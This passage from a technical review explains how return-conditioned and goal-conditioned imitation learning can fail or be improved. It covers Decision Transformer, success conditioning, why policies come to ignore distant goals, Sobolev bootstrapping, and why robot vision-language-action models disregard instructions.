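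The loss doesn't force the line to continue beyond the recorded outcomes, but the low-scoring demonstrations do help the network find it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues see this as the main advantage over cloning only the best trajectories, which discards the rest of the data. But the gap between the recorded and requested outcomes grows quickly with the number of choices. With 20 choices instead of ten, a perfect trajectory occurs about once in a million tries.

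High scores can also be more common after the worse first action. In a problem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed, the first action leads to one of two places. In the better place, a good move earns 1 point, but the demonstrators make it 10% of the time. In the worse place, a good move earns half a point, and they make it half the time. Earning 3 points takes three good moves in the better place, which has a probability of 0.1%, or six in the worse place, which has a probability of 1.6%.

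Raising the requested score therefore makes the ideal clone more likely to choose the worse place, until the request exceeds the highest score possible there. The clone favours the better place only above that level. In a 20-step task, fewer than one in ten billion trajectories score that high. A network that extrapolated the trend in the recorded scores would keep assigning more probability to the worse place as the request rose, even past that point.

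The researchers found a similar failure in a simulation where a point moved around a plane. The recordings were random walks that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was a region in the centre. In one version, the reward was +1 for each step in the goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it. Almost any random walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained in the goal region, so high scores were extremely rare. RvS and Decision Transformer never learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, both did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

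Return conditioning can also outperform TD learning. Decision Transformer did better than implicit Q-learning when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. The demonstrations were good but not perfect, and they covered few states, which makes TD learning difficult. The TD methods improved when trained on 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task.

### Asking again at every step

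In the ten-choice task, keeping the request consistent can make the ideal clone choose incorrectly to match it. If the best demonstration scored 9 and the user requests 9, the clone scores exactly 9. When its first nine choices are all correct, the remaining request is 0, so it gets the last choice wrong.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the consistency condition. At each step, their method requests the highest remaining return that any demonstration earned from the current state. Suppose the policy in the ten-choice task knows only which choice it has reached. About 16 of the 500 demonstrations get the last five choices right, so the policy can request every remaining point from the sixth choice on, and usually from the third. This is a form of stitching, because the best ending may come from a different demonstration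 than the best beginning.

Liu and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as one with any consistent request. The advantage depends on outcomes being predictable. In the earlier example of a certain 0.9 points and a gamble for 1, the highest recorded return is 1, so the new method would gamble too. They also give error bounds for environments with chance, but those bounds measure how close the learned policy comes to the one that requests the best recorded return, which is the wrong policy to aim for in the gambling example.

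In practice, a network has to estimate the best recorded return, which is harder when good outcomes are rare. In one maze, some recordings started at the left and reached the goal, while others started at the bottom and never did. To reach the goal from the bottom, the policy had to combine parts of both kinds of recording. When 10% of the recordings reached the goal, the policy succeeded if the requested return was at roughly the 95th percentile of recorded returns, but failed at the 85th. When 1% reached the goal, it failed at the 90th percentile and succeeded at the 99th.

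The researchers also tested simulated walking and running robots. They gave ordinary RvS fixed requests at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. On the scale below, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100:

| Robot and recordings | 70% | 90% | 110% | Best recorded return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, middling policy | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
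| Cheetah, an agent's training history | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 38.7 |
| Hopper, middling and expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 | 100.8 |
| Walker, middling and expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |
| **Total, nine datasets** | **490.6** | **523.7** | **502.7** | **601.9** |

Requesting a better outcome produced one when the recordings included expert behaviour, but made the cheetah slower when they did not. A single fixed request therefore cannot suit every dataset, and the new method helps mainly by using the data to choose a suitable request.

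The new method did not solve tasks that required a lot of stitching. It raised the score from about 60 to 65 in a small ant maze, but both methods scored below 1 in a medium-sized one. Liu and colleagues prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can in principle find the best policy the data support. Earlier theoretical guarantees of this kind covered only methods related to TD learning.

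### Common goals can crowd out rare ones

A goal can be rare in the data because the agent that collected the data was seldom asked to reach it. Eysenbach and colleagues show that GCBC can then make the agent worse at reaching that goal than it was before. They describe GCBC as two steps. The first averages the actions taken in each state, regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing. The second raises the share of actions that led to the requested goal. The second step always helps, but sometimes not enough to make up for the harm done by the first.

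Suppose an agent at a fork turns right 90% of the time when asked for an orange goal and left 90% of the time when asked for a blue one. Turning right leads to the orange goal 80% of the time, and turning left leads there 20% of the time. The agent therefore reaches the orange goal 74% of the time when asked for it. If nine out of ten requests are for the blue goal, right turns make up only 18% of the data. When asked for the orange goal, the ideal clone turns right 47% of the time and reaches the goal 48% of the time.

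Eysenbach and colleagues prove that such a decline is possible using a problem with one state and two equally common tasks, where GCBC lowers the average return by about 13%. In another problem, with three actions and three tasks, they apply GCBC repeatedly, each time to data from the latest policy. This produces the best policy for one task, but the final policies for the other two are worse than the initial ones. More data or a larger network would not help, because these calculations already assume a perfect fit.

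Their correction trains a second clone, π_N(a | s), that receives no goal. The new policy is then

π̃(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

where β(a | s, g) is what the agent did before when it had goal g. Dividing by the second clone removes the average, which leaves only how much each action helps. At the fork, the corrected policy turns right 97% of the time for the orange goal and succeeds on 78% of attempts. The method needs to know which goal the agent was pursuing, which recordings of free play do not show.

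The researchers prove that repeating this correction leads to a nearly optimal policy when the numbers of states, actions and goals are finite. The proof also requires a filter that reuses a trajectory for a new goal only if the agent would have been about as likely to produce it while pursuing that goal as while pursuing the original one. They left the filter out of their main experiments, so the guarantee does not cover the version tested there.

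On the standard GCSL tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. The median gain was 149% when the researchers made some actions much more common than others in the data, and 62% when they made some goals more common. They suggest that ordinary benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are nearly balanced.

### What imitating successes achieves

If only one outcome matters, a simpler procedure is to run a policy, keep the successful trajectories and imitate them. Developers of language models often do this with answers that pass a check. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, identified the optimisation problem that this procedure solves. It finds the largest estimated improvement in the success rate, subject to a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. The measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence, which for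 a single state is

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a) (π₊(a) / π₀(a) − 1)²

where π₀ is the old policy, π₊ is the new one and the sum runs over all actions. Nobody has to choose the limit, because the data set it. It equals what Russo calls the action-influence, the square of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean. At every state, the action-influence, the distance moved and the relative gain from the new choice of action are exactly equal. For the block and the post, all three are 0.48, which matches the rise in success from 26% to 38%.

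Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the old policy chooses evenly between them. The conditioned policy chooses the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the possible gain. Rare actions also gain little. Under a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence from the old policy, an action's maximum new probability grows with the square root of its old probability. Ignoring constants, an action that the old policy took once in 10,000 times could rise to about 1%. Under a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure, it could rise to about 11%.

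These guarantees hold only if "success" means what the user wants. With graded scores, people often count every trajectory above some threshold as a success, and Russo shows that this can help or hurt. In his example, 99 actions have an average score of 0.5 but mostly score near 0 or near 1, while one action reliably scores about 0.9. If success means scoring above 0.8, the reliable action succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitation favours the right action. With a threshold of 0.99, the rates fall to about 1.5% and 6%, and imitation favours the volatile actions. Asking a Decision Transformer for a return above the theoretical maximum risks the same mistake.

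Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the procedure, each time starting from the improved policy, converges under mild conditions to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. Convergence can be slow. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it takes 230 rounds before the policy chooses the better one 99% of the time. For tasks with many steps, their upper bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of the required accuracy, and that power can be arbitrarily large.

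Neither result helps with an outcome the first policy never reaches. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its relative success, so an action whose probability starts at zero is never chosen. Russo assumes that success is possible from every state. Brun and Sun remove any state from which the first policy never earns a reward and treat reaching it as the end of the task. Both results also use exact probabilities, so their guarantees don't cover a success that is possible but missing from a limited dataset.

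In the ten-choice task, if only a perfect score counts as success, one round of exact conditioning gives a perfect policy, because every perfect trajectory contains all ten correct choices. But with 500 demonstrations, there is a 61% chance that none is perfect, leaving nothing to imitate. Russo also describes a less strict rule, which counts each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its score as a fraction of the maximum. About 250 of the demonstrations would then count, but the first round would raise the chance of each correct choice only from 50% to 55%. Reaching 99% would take 38 rounds, each using new trials from the latest policy.

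### A score that neither demonstrator earned

Ghugare and colleagues tested a request that none of these guarantees cover. Their agent has a first-person view of a simulated room and can move forward or back, turn, or pick something up. Its task is to collect two keys, each worth one point, and return to the start. The researchers controlled the agent by hand to record two kinds of demonstration, and in each kind it collects only one of the keys. They then asked the policy trained on these recordings for 2 points.

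A perfect score in the ten-choice task is rare, but enough random demonstrations would eventually include one, whereas the two demonstrators here would never earn 2 points, however many times they were recorded. The network was trained on no return above 1, so it had to extrapolate from the first step. It would still have to extrapolate after the agent collected one key. If the program subtracts points as they arrive, the requested return would then be 1, but no demonstrator who already had a key ever earned another point.

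Imitating successes is impossible on this task because the recordings contain none. They do show how to fetch each key, however, and temporal augmentation improved RvS's results here too.

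## Why training can teach a policy to ignore its goal

A policy can also do badly on goals that the data cover, because training has left the goal with little effect on its actions. Cloning trains a policy to use the goal only as far as it helps predict the demonstrated action. If the current state already predicts that action well, as in the older D4RL mazes, a policy can ignore the goal and still reach nearly the lowest possible loss.

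### How much the goal reveals about the action

Information theory provides a measure of how much the goal helps. The conditional entropy H(A | S) is the average uncertainty about the demonstrator's action for someone who knows only the state. H(A | S, G) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the goal. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G)

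In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao call this the action-goal mutual information. It is never negative, and is zero when the goal adds nothing to what the state reveals about the action. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

The same entropies set the lowest possible losses. With unlimited data, no policy can get its average loss below H(A | S, G), and no policy that ignores the goal can get below H(A | S). The gap, I(A; G | S), is therefore the whole cost of ignoring the goal. (The GCBC loss uses natural logarithms, so one bit adds about 0.69 to it.)

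For example, suppose the demonstrators always move a red, a green and a blue block into a tray, in random order. At the start, all three blocks are on the table, and the action is the choice of which one to pick up first. Each choice has a probability of one third, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Hindsight relabelling can use any later state as the goal:

| Blocks in the tray in the goal | Possible first picks | Uncertainty left | Information from the goal |
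|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 1 | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| The first two | 2 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| All three | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

When the goal shows all three blocks in the tray, a network can ignore it without increasing its training loss or acting wrongly, because any block is a good one to start with. But the same network can pick the wrong block when a user gives it a goal with only the red block in the tray. Suppose 10% of the training goals show one block in the tray and 90% show all three. On average, the goal then gives only 0.16 bits of information about which block to pick first. An ideal clone would still pick the right block for the one-block goals, since those examples are part of the loss. But using the goal reduces the average loss by only a tenth as much as it would if every goal showed one block, so a network with limited data and training may never learn to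 do it well.

The goal also adds no information if the policy can infer it from the state. *LangForce* (2026) and *APT* (2026) use this to explain why robots ignore written instructions: if each scene in the training data nearly always comes with the same instruction, ignoring the instruction barely raises the loss.

Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, measured how weak the link between one action and the goal can be. Mutual information is symmetric, so they could measure how much an action reveals about the future instead of how much the goal reveals about the action. They trained networks to pick out the true future state from a batch of candidates, using noisy recordings of a simulated arm moving one block. Adding the next action to the current state improved accuracy by only about 4.5 percentage points, while adding the next 30 actions improved it by about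 9.5 points. But the agents did best with chunks of five actions and almost never succeeded with 30, because a policy that outputs 30 actions at once is much harder to learn.

Goal information can also get lost before it reaches the policy. Many systems compress the goal G into a short code Z. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that this raises the lowest possible loss by I(A; G | S, Z), the information about the action A that the goal provides but the state S and the code do not. For example, if an agent moves along a line and the code records only the distance to the goal, a goal one step to the left has the same code as a goal one step to the right. The code is enough to predict how long the trip will take, but not to choose a direction.

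Codes that networks learn while estimating values can have this flaw. Hyeon and colleagues replaced such a code with one learned alongside the policy, in a method that uses one network to choose waypoints and another to choose actions. The success rate rose from 16% to 41% on simulated tasks with three blocks, and from 1% to 28% on tasks with four.

### Why distant goals reveal less

In the table above, the information falls as the goal moves further into the future. Zhou, Dong and Kao prove that it can never rise, provided that the demonstrator chooses each action from the current state alone. The proof takes a nearer and a later state from the same trajectory and counts the information that they jointly give about the first action. It can be counted in either order:

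I(A; near, far | S) = I(A; near | S) + I(A; far | S, near)

I(A; near, far | S) = I(A; far | S) + I(A; near | S, far)

The last term of the first line is zero. Whatever the first action did, its effect on the later state passes through the nearer one, so anyone who knows the nearer state learns nothing more about the action from the later one. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(A; near | S) − I(A; far | S) = I(A; near | S, far) ≥ 0

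The right side is the information the nearer state adds if we already know the later one. For example, if the red and green blocks are both in the tray, a picture from earlier in the recording would show which went in first. That adds one bit, which is the drop from 1.58 to 0.58.

The information strictly decreases only if trajectories with different first actions later merge. This happens when a demonstrator makes a mistake and then corrects it, because the final state no longer shows the mistake. It also happens when the steps of a task can be done in several orders, such as the six possible orders for moving three blocks.

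Recordings from several people can violate the proof's assumption. Suppose one person always steers the arm left around a post and on to the tray, while another always steers it right and on to a shelf. Both routes pass through the same state just past the post, so the first move can't be inferred from a goal there, whereas a goal at the tray or the shelf determines it. In data like these, a distant goal can be more informative about the first move than a near one.

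Training usually mixes goals at many distances. The information in the mixture is at most the average of the information at each distance. Shifting the mixture towards distant goals lowers that limit.

### How far the policy can move from the behaviour prior

Zhou, Dong and Kao also limit how much a policy can differ from the behaviour prior, β(a | s), which ignores the goal. Their bound covers reinforcement learning as well as cloning. It concerns a policy π* that starts from the ideal clone and raises the probability of actions with a high estimated value Q, by multiplying each probability by e^(Q/α) and rescaling. The bound is

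E[TV(π*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ²] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. Δ is the difference in Q between the best and worst actions in the data for a given state and goal. The smaller α is, the more strongly the values affect the policy. E is the average over the state-goal pairs in the training data, and information is measured in nats.

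The proof compares both the prior and π* with the ideal clone. The action-goal information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clone and the prior, so when the information is small, the clone is close to the prior. When Δ is small, the values hardly differ between actions, so multiplying by them changes the clone little, and π* is close to the clone. When both quantities are small, the triangle inequality therefore implies that π* is close to the prior.

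For cloning, the bound contains only the information term. When the goal has all three blocks in the tray, that term is zero, so the ideal clone must match the prior exactly. With two blocks, the bound limits the squared distance from the prior to 0.41, and the true value is 0.11. With one block, the limit is 1.10, which doesn't restrict the policy because the squared distance cannot exceed 1. The bound can therefore prove that a policy must nearly ignore its goal, but not that the policy will use it.

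Reinforcement learning also gets information about the goal from values, but this information shrinks with distance too. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, each step of delay multiplies this by 0.99, and a wrong move wastes two steps. When the goal is 10 steps away, the right action is worth 0.018 more than the wrong one. At 500 steps, the difference is 0.00013, which errors in the value estimates can easily hide. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* had already traced poor results on long tasks to difficulties in learning both values and policies. The decline in goal information with distance is an additional cause, and it affects even policies that don't use values.

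### Varying the training distance alone

The effect of training on distant goals is hard to isolate in an ordinary test. A policy that fails on a distant goal may fail just because the task is long. Training a policy only on nearby goals doesn't isolate the effect either, because the distant test goal is then outside its training distribution.

Zhou, Dong and Kao avoided this problem with an oracle planner, a program that can solve each task. During the test, the planner gave the policy a series of waypoints, each a fixed number of steps ahead along an optimal route. The researchers kept the tasks and the distance to the waypoints the same and changed only the goals used in training.

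The tests used four simulated environments from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). Three involved moving two, three and four blocks respectively, and the fourth was a scene with tasks that required up to eight actions in a row. A goal in this benchmark is a complete state, including the positions of the arm and every object.

The researchers first varied how often training used distant goals, but kept every distance possible. As distant goals became more common, cloned policies got much worse at the tasks, even though the waypoints were no further away than before. In a second version of the experiment, they drew goals evenly from all distances up to a maximum, and raising that maximum had a similar effect.

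Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less. The size of the difference depended on whether they learned from the value estimates by weighting recorded actions or by adjusting their own actions to raise the estimated value. It also depended on whether the policy could represent several different good actions or only variations around one.

Policies could still perform well when training included some distant goals, as long as most goals were near, so distance alone does not explain these results. The researchers therefore also made the training goals less informative directly, by replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of them with random states from the dataset. All the methods, including those that used values, then got worse at reaching nearby waypoints.

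In the three-block example, unrelated goals sharply reduce the information a goal gives about the demonstrator's first pick. If every goal has one block in the tray and three quarters of the goals come from randomly chosen recordings, the goal matches the first pick only half of the time, and the information drops from 1.58 bits to 0.09. Even an ideal clone would often pick up the wrong block, because the unrelated goals look just like the real ones. In the simulations, an ideal clone could probably have told them apart, since a random state would usually have several blocks in different places. The decline in the simulations therefore suggests that the networks learned to discount unrelated goals and then discounted nearby ones as well.

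The results for distant goals have another possible explanation. Allowing longer delays adds recordings in which the arm wandered before arriving somewhere close by. Without a time limit, the ideal clone averages over all delays, so it would wander more on the way to nearby waypoints even if it used the goal fully. The experiments do not separate this effect from a network's failure to use the goal.

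The waypoints were nearby states of a kind that training covered, so the study explains why a policy might make weak use of any goal. A policy that barely responds to familiar goals may well respond just as weakly to unfamiliar ones and fall back on the behaviour prior, but Zhou, Dong and Kao did not measure failure on new goals.

### Sensitivity to the goal and to the state

Mutual information is difficult to measure inside a trained network, so the researchers measured how much small changes in the input changed the action. They calculated the policy's Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives:

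J(s) = ∂μ/∂s and J(g) = ∂μ/∂g

Here μ is the average action the policy outputs. If J(g) is close to zero, a small change in the goal barely changes the action. The measure was the goal's share of the total size of both tables, averaged over 1,024 random state-goal pairs at each distance.

As training goals became more distant, the goal's share fell and the state's share rose. This happened in both cloning and reinforcement learning, and in every type of policy tested. The policies became less sensitive to goals at all distances, even those a few steps away. In cloned policies, sensitivity to the goal collapsed. Mixing in unrelated goals had a similar effect.

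Some loss of sensitivity to the goal is reasonable. Before the arm grips a block, for instance, its movements need not depend on exactly where the block should end up. But a weak response to nearby goals is a fault, because those goals usually determine the next action.

Local sensitivity and mutual information can differ, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a policy picks up the red block for any goal in the left half of the table and the blue block for any goal in the right half. The goal completely determines its choice, yet J(g) is zero everywhere except at the dividing line. A policy can also react strongly to irrelevant details of the goal. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that robot policies can remain sensitive to an instruction without following it.

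Other evidence does link a policy's use of goal information to success. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that predict future video frames before choosing actions. They found that models that relied less on the predicted frames did worse on new combinations of familiar tasks.

### Copying how a short-range policy responds

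If distant goals make a policy insensitive, a policy trained only on nearby goals could serve as its teacher. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, had already developed a method of this kind, called SAW. They found that recorded actions tend to suit a state reached soon afterwards better than they suit a distant goal, which makes nearby goals easier to learn from. SAW has three stages:

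1. Train a value function to estimate how soon the agent can reach each goal.
2. Train a teacher policy only on nearby goals, such as states up to 10 steps ahead in the block tasks.
3. Train a student policy on goals at all distances. For each distant goal g, take a waypoint w from the recording and pull the student's action probabilities for g towards the teacher's for w. Waypoints that bring the agent closer to g count for more.

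As with planning invariance, the last stage relies on the best action for the waypoint also being the best one for the goal.

Sobolev bootstrapping, the new method from Zhou, Dong and Kao, adds a penalty to the third stage:

‖J_student(s) − J_teacher(s)‖²

Its name comes from Sobolev training, in which a network learns to match another function's derivatives as well as its outputs. The student learns what the teacher does in a state and how the teacher's action would change if, for example, a block were slightly further left. The penalty covers only derivatives with respect to the state, because the two policies receive different goals.

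The researchers tested the method on 16 OGBench tasks, this time without the oracle planner. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 40% | 57% |
| Three blocks | 4% | 30% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 3% |
| Scene with several objects | 63% | 74% |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 26% | 41% |
| Ant, giant maze | 73% | 87% |

These gains are relative to SAW, which is not always the best starting point. On a smaller 3×3 puzzle, the new method raised success from 9% to 15%, while a version of implicit Q-learning reached 95%.

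Although the penalty did not involve the goal, the student also became more sensitive to the goal. It responded more selectively to the state. In a task with three blocks, SAW's policy responded to all of them at once and failed at the first step. With Sobolev bootstrapping, the policy responded mainly to the block it was moving and completed the task.

Another test required policies to move a single block while leaving the others in place. Success rose from 18% to 74% with three blocks on the table, and from 2% to 35% with four. Penalizing all sensitivity to the state reached at most 24% with three blocks and 2% with four. Reducing sensitivity to the whole state is therefore not enough, and the student seems to benefit from learning which parts of it matter.

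The researchers present the method as a test of whether sensitivity affects performance, but the teacher's derivatives also give the student information about how to act in slightly different states. That could improve the student even if its use of the goal stayed the same, which makes it harder to say why the method works.

The teacher was also a smaller network than the student, which alone could have made the behaviour smoother. With both networks the same size, the method still scored 55% with two blocks and 30% with three, so network size does not explain those gains. Its score fell from 87% to 80% in the giant ant maze, and it scored 35% in the giant humanoid maze, the same as SAW.

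The penalty's effect also depends on how the waypoints are chosen. The researchers added the same penalty to RIS, an older method in which a network generates waypoints instead of taking them from recordings. Success rose in all nine mazes, but stayed at 3% with three blocks and fell from 81% to 59% with one. They suggest that copying the teacher's derivatives can do harm when the generated waypoints are poor. Computing the penalty also lengthened training, from 0.46 to 0.75 hours on the four-block task and from 0.46 to 1.75 hours in the giant humanoid maze.

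## Robots given new instructions or goal images

General-purpose robots usually receive their goals as written instructions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a chunk of actions. When a user asks for something new, a VLA may fumble, or it may skilfully carry out a familiar task instead. In recent experiments, researchers have traced many of these wrong-task failures to demonstrations in which each scene always appeared with the same instruction and movement.

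### Guessing the task from the scene

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to answer questions about images. They add a part that outputs actions and train the result on robot demonstrations. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters, 860 million of them in the part that outputs actions. Training approximately minimises the goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) loss, with an instruction in place of a goal state.

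Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *LA4VLA* that one recorded demonstration can have thousands of images, each paired with an action, but usually has only one instruction. Operators also tend to record the same task repeatedly in the same scene. *LangForce* points out that if every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy that imitates the recordings perfectly just does what operators usually did in that scene, and the instruction has no effect.

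*LangForce* tested in three pilot experiments how well a vision-language-action model (VLA) could do without instructions, even in training. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded on 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary VLA.

The second experiment used LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks. In three of them, each scene has a single task, and the VLA without instructions succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, and the VLA succeeded 9.8% of the time without instructions and 97.4% with them. Choosing one of that set's ten tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

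In the third experiment, the researchers trained models on two large collections of real robot recordings. The loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, a difference the researchers consider small. But in a simulation that looked unlike the recordings, the VLA without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary version of the same model scored 55.2%.

These experiments show that a policy can often succeed without instructions, but the ordinary VLA clearly used them when several tasks shared a scene, and probably in the unfamiliar simulation too.

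Lin and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model that had been trained with instructions. They gave it short commands, such as moving an object down or to the left, and changed the image while keeping the command fixed. The predicted movement went in the requested direction in 98% of cases with the original image, 63% with a blank image, and 35% with an image from a recording of the opposite movement, where chance would give 50%. The result with the conflicting image is better evidence that vision can override language, because a blank image was itself unfamiliar to the network.

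### Making the instruction matter

*LangForce* also proposes a correction that trains the network in two ways at once. The correction adds 64 tokens to the input. A token is a list of numbers that represents a word, a patch of an image or another piece of input. The part of the network that outputs actions receives information only from these 64 tokens.

The language model reads its input from left to right, so extra tokens placed before the instruction can carry information only from the image, and the network learns from them what usually happens in that scene. Tokens placed after the instruction carry information from both. Another term in the loss is lower when the extra tokens help predict the instruction better than the image alone does. The robot uses only the second arrangement, so the correction does not slow it down.

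In the unfamiliar simulation, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, although adding the tokens without the new loss had already raised it to 57.5%. On the 24 tabletop tasks, average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A test with a real arm measures instruction-following more directly, because the demonstrations of picking up four vegetables all came from the same scene. The corrected VLA succeeded on 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the ordinary one. When the block was a colour missing from the demonstrations, success rose from 2 to 9 attempts out of 30.

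Lin and colleagues removed the images from part of the training. They cut existing recordings into 33,000 short movements, described each in words, and trained a policy to predict the movements from the descriptions and the robot's own position. Combining this with ordinary pretraining raised average success on real tasks to 83.3%, 45 percentage points above a policy with no robot pretraining. Any pretraining would produce some of that gain, but training on descriptions alone did better than a matched amount of ordinary pretraining.

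*LangForce* calls better data the more fundamental solution. It recommends collecting demonstrations of several tasks in each scene, so that a policy cannot predict the action without using the instruction.

### Moving the object or changing the request

Varying the instructions in each scene may not be enough, because a policy can also associate an instruction with a fixed movement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs on altered LIBERO tasks. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In the other, they kept the scene and requested a different object or task. The success rates were:

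| VLA | Original tasks | Object moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 11.2% | 27.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |

The first column averages four sets of tasks and the others average three, but this cannot account for such large drops.

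The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed to find out how the arms were choosing where to reach. Suppose the demonstrations show an arm picking up soup from the left of one scene and butter from the right of another. The first scene also has butter at the back, and a user now asks for it. An arm that follows the scene's usual task goes left, to the soup. An arm that associates the word "butter" with a place goes right, where the butter was in the other scene. Only an arm that uses the instruction and the image together goes to the back.

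OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA usually went to the place for the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in the demonstrations, which they call the instruction shortcut. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the same behaviour in two VLA designs, where the instruction selects a familiar type of movement and the camera images only adjust how the arm carries it out. The paper suggests preventing this with demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes.

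The further the researchers moved an object, the less often π0.5 reached it. It reached all objects moved by less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those moved further. Visual feedback may be enough to correct a movement that ends near the object, but not to redirect the arm to a distant position.

### Blocking two routes through the network

π0.5 often missed the moved object even though the network had located it. In a transformer, the type of network used here, tokens collect information from one another through a process called attention. After the researchers moved an object, the tokens for its name attended strongly to its new position. In π0 and π0-FAST, they did not. All three models started from the same vision-language model, which did follow moved objects, so π0 and π0-FAST seem to have lost the ability during robot training.

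Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's actions. In the first, which they call the grounding pathway, image tokens collect information from the instruction, and action tokens collect it from the image. In the direct pathway, action tokens read the instruction without going through the image. The test had 200 attempts with moved objects, and the researchers left out grasps that a memorised location could explain:

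| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 of 200 |

So π0.5 did use the object's position in the image, but the direct pathway often pulled the arm towards the old location. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts when the direct pathway was blocked. When the object is in its usual place, both pathways guide the arm to it, so training does little to make the network favour the image.

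The researchers used this result to correct the actions while the robot runs, without further training. π0.5 generates actions by starting from noise and adjusting it in small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, the direction and size of the adjustment. The correction replaces it with

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

where v_g is the change in v caused by the grounding pathway and v_d is the change caused by the direct one. This strengthens the influence of the object's visible position and removes the direct influence of the instruction.

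The correction raised average success with moved objects from 31.7% to 44.7%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The arm had never reached a moved milk carton before the correction, but reached it in 46 of 50 attempts afterward. The network's weights did not change, so the arm already had the skill to pick up the milk in its new place. The correction did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the network had not clearly located in the image. It also helped little with changed instructions, where success rose from 29.6% to 34.3%.

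Strengthening the influence of the whole instruction can make a policy less successful. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes comparing the actions predicted with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this raised π0.5's success from 12.3% to 17.9% when the scene stayed the same and the request changed. But when objects moved, it lowered success from 31.7% to 29.6%, because it also strengthened the policy's tendency to move towards the old locations.

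### Which words affect the actions

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions given to two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, for 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings. They replaced words with synonyms or broader terms (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

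Their method, activation patching, measures where in the network a changed instruction affects the predicted actions. It runs the network with the changed instruction but restores one layer's internal values from a run with the original instruction. If the error in the predicted actions changes a lot, that layer carries information that affects the actions. Because this is slow, the researchers mostly used a faster approximation and checked it on some layers.

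Both models responded strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but only weakly to synonyms and instructions that named absent objects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym for a present one.

The results for π0.5 are less certain because the approximation's correlation with full patching was only 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T N1.7. For reversed directions, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign in some layers. The researchers also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a model that correctly turned right when "left" was changed to "right" would show a larger error. The measurements therefore show that words influence the predicted actions, which no robot carried out, but they don't show that the model understands the words.

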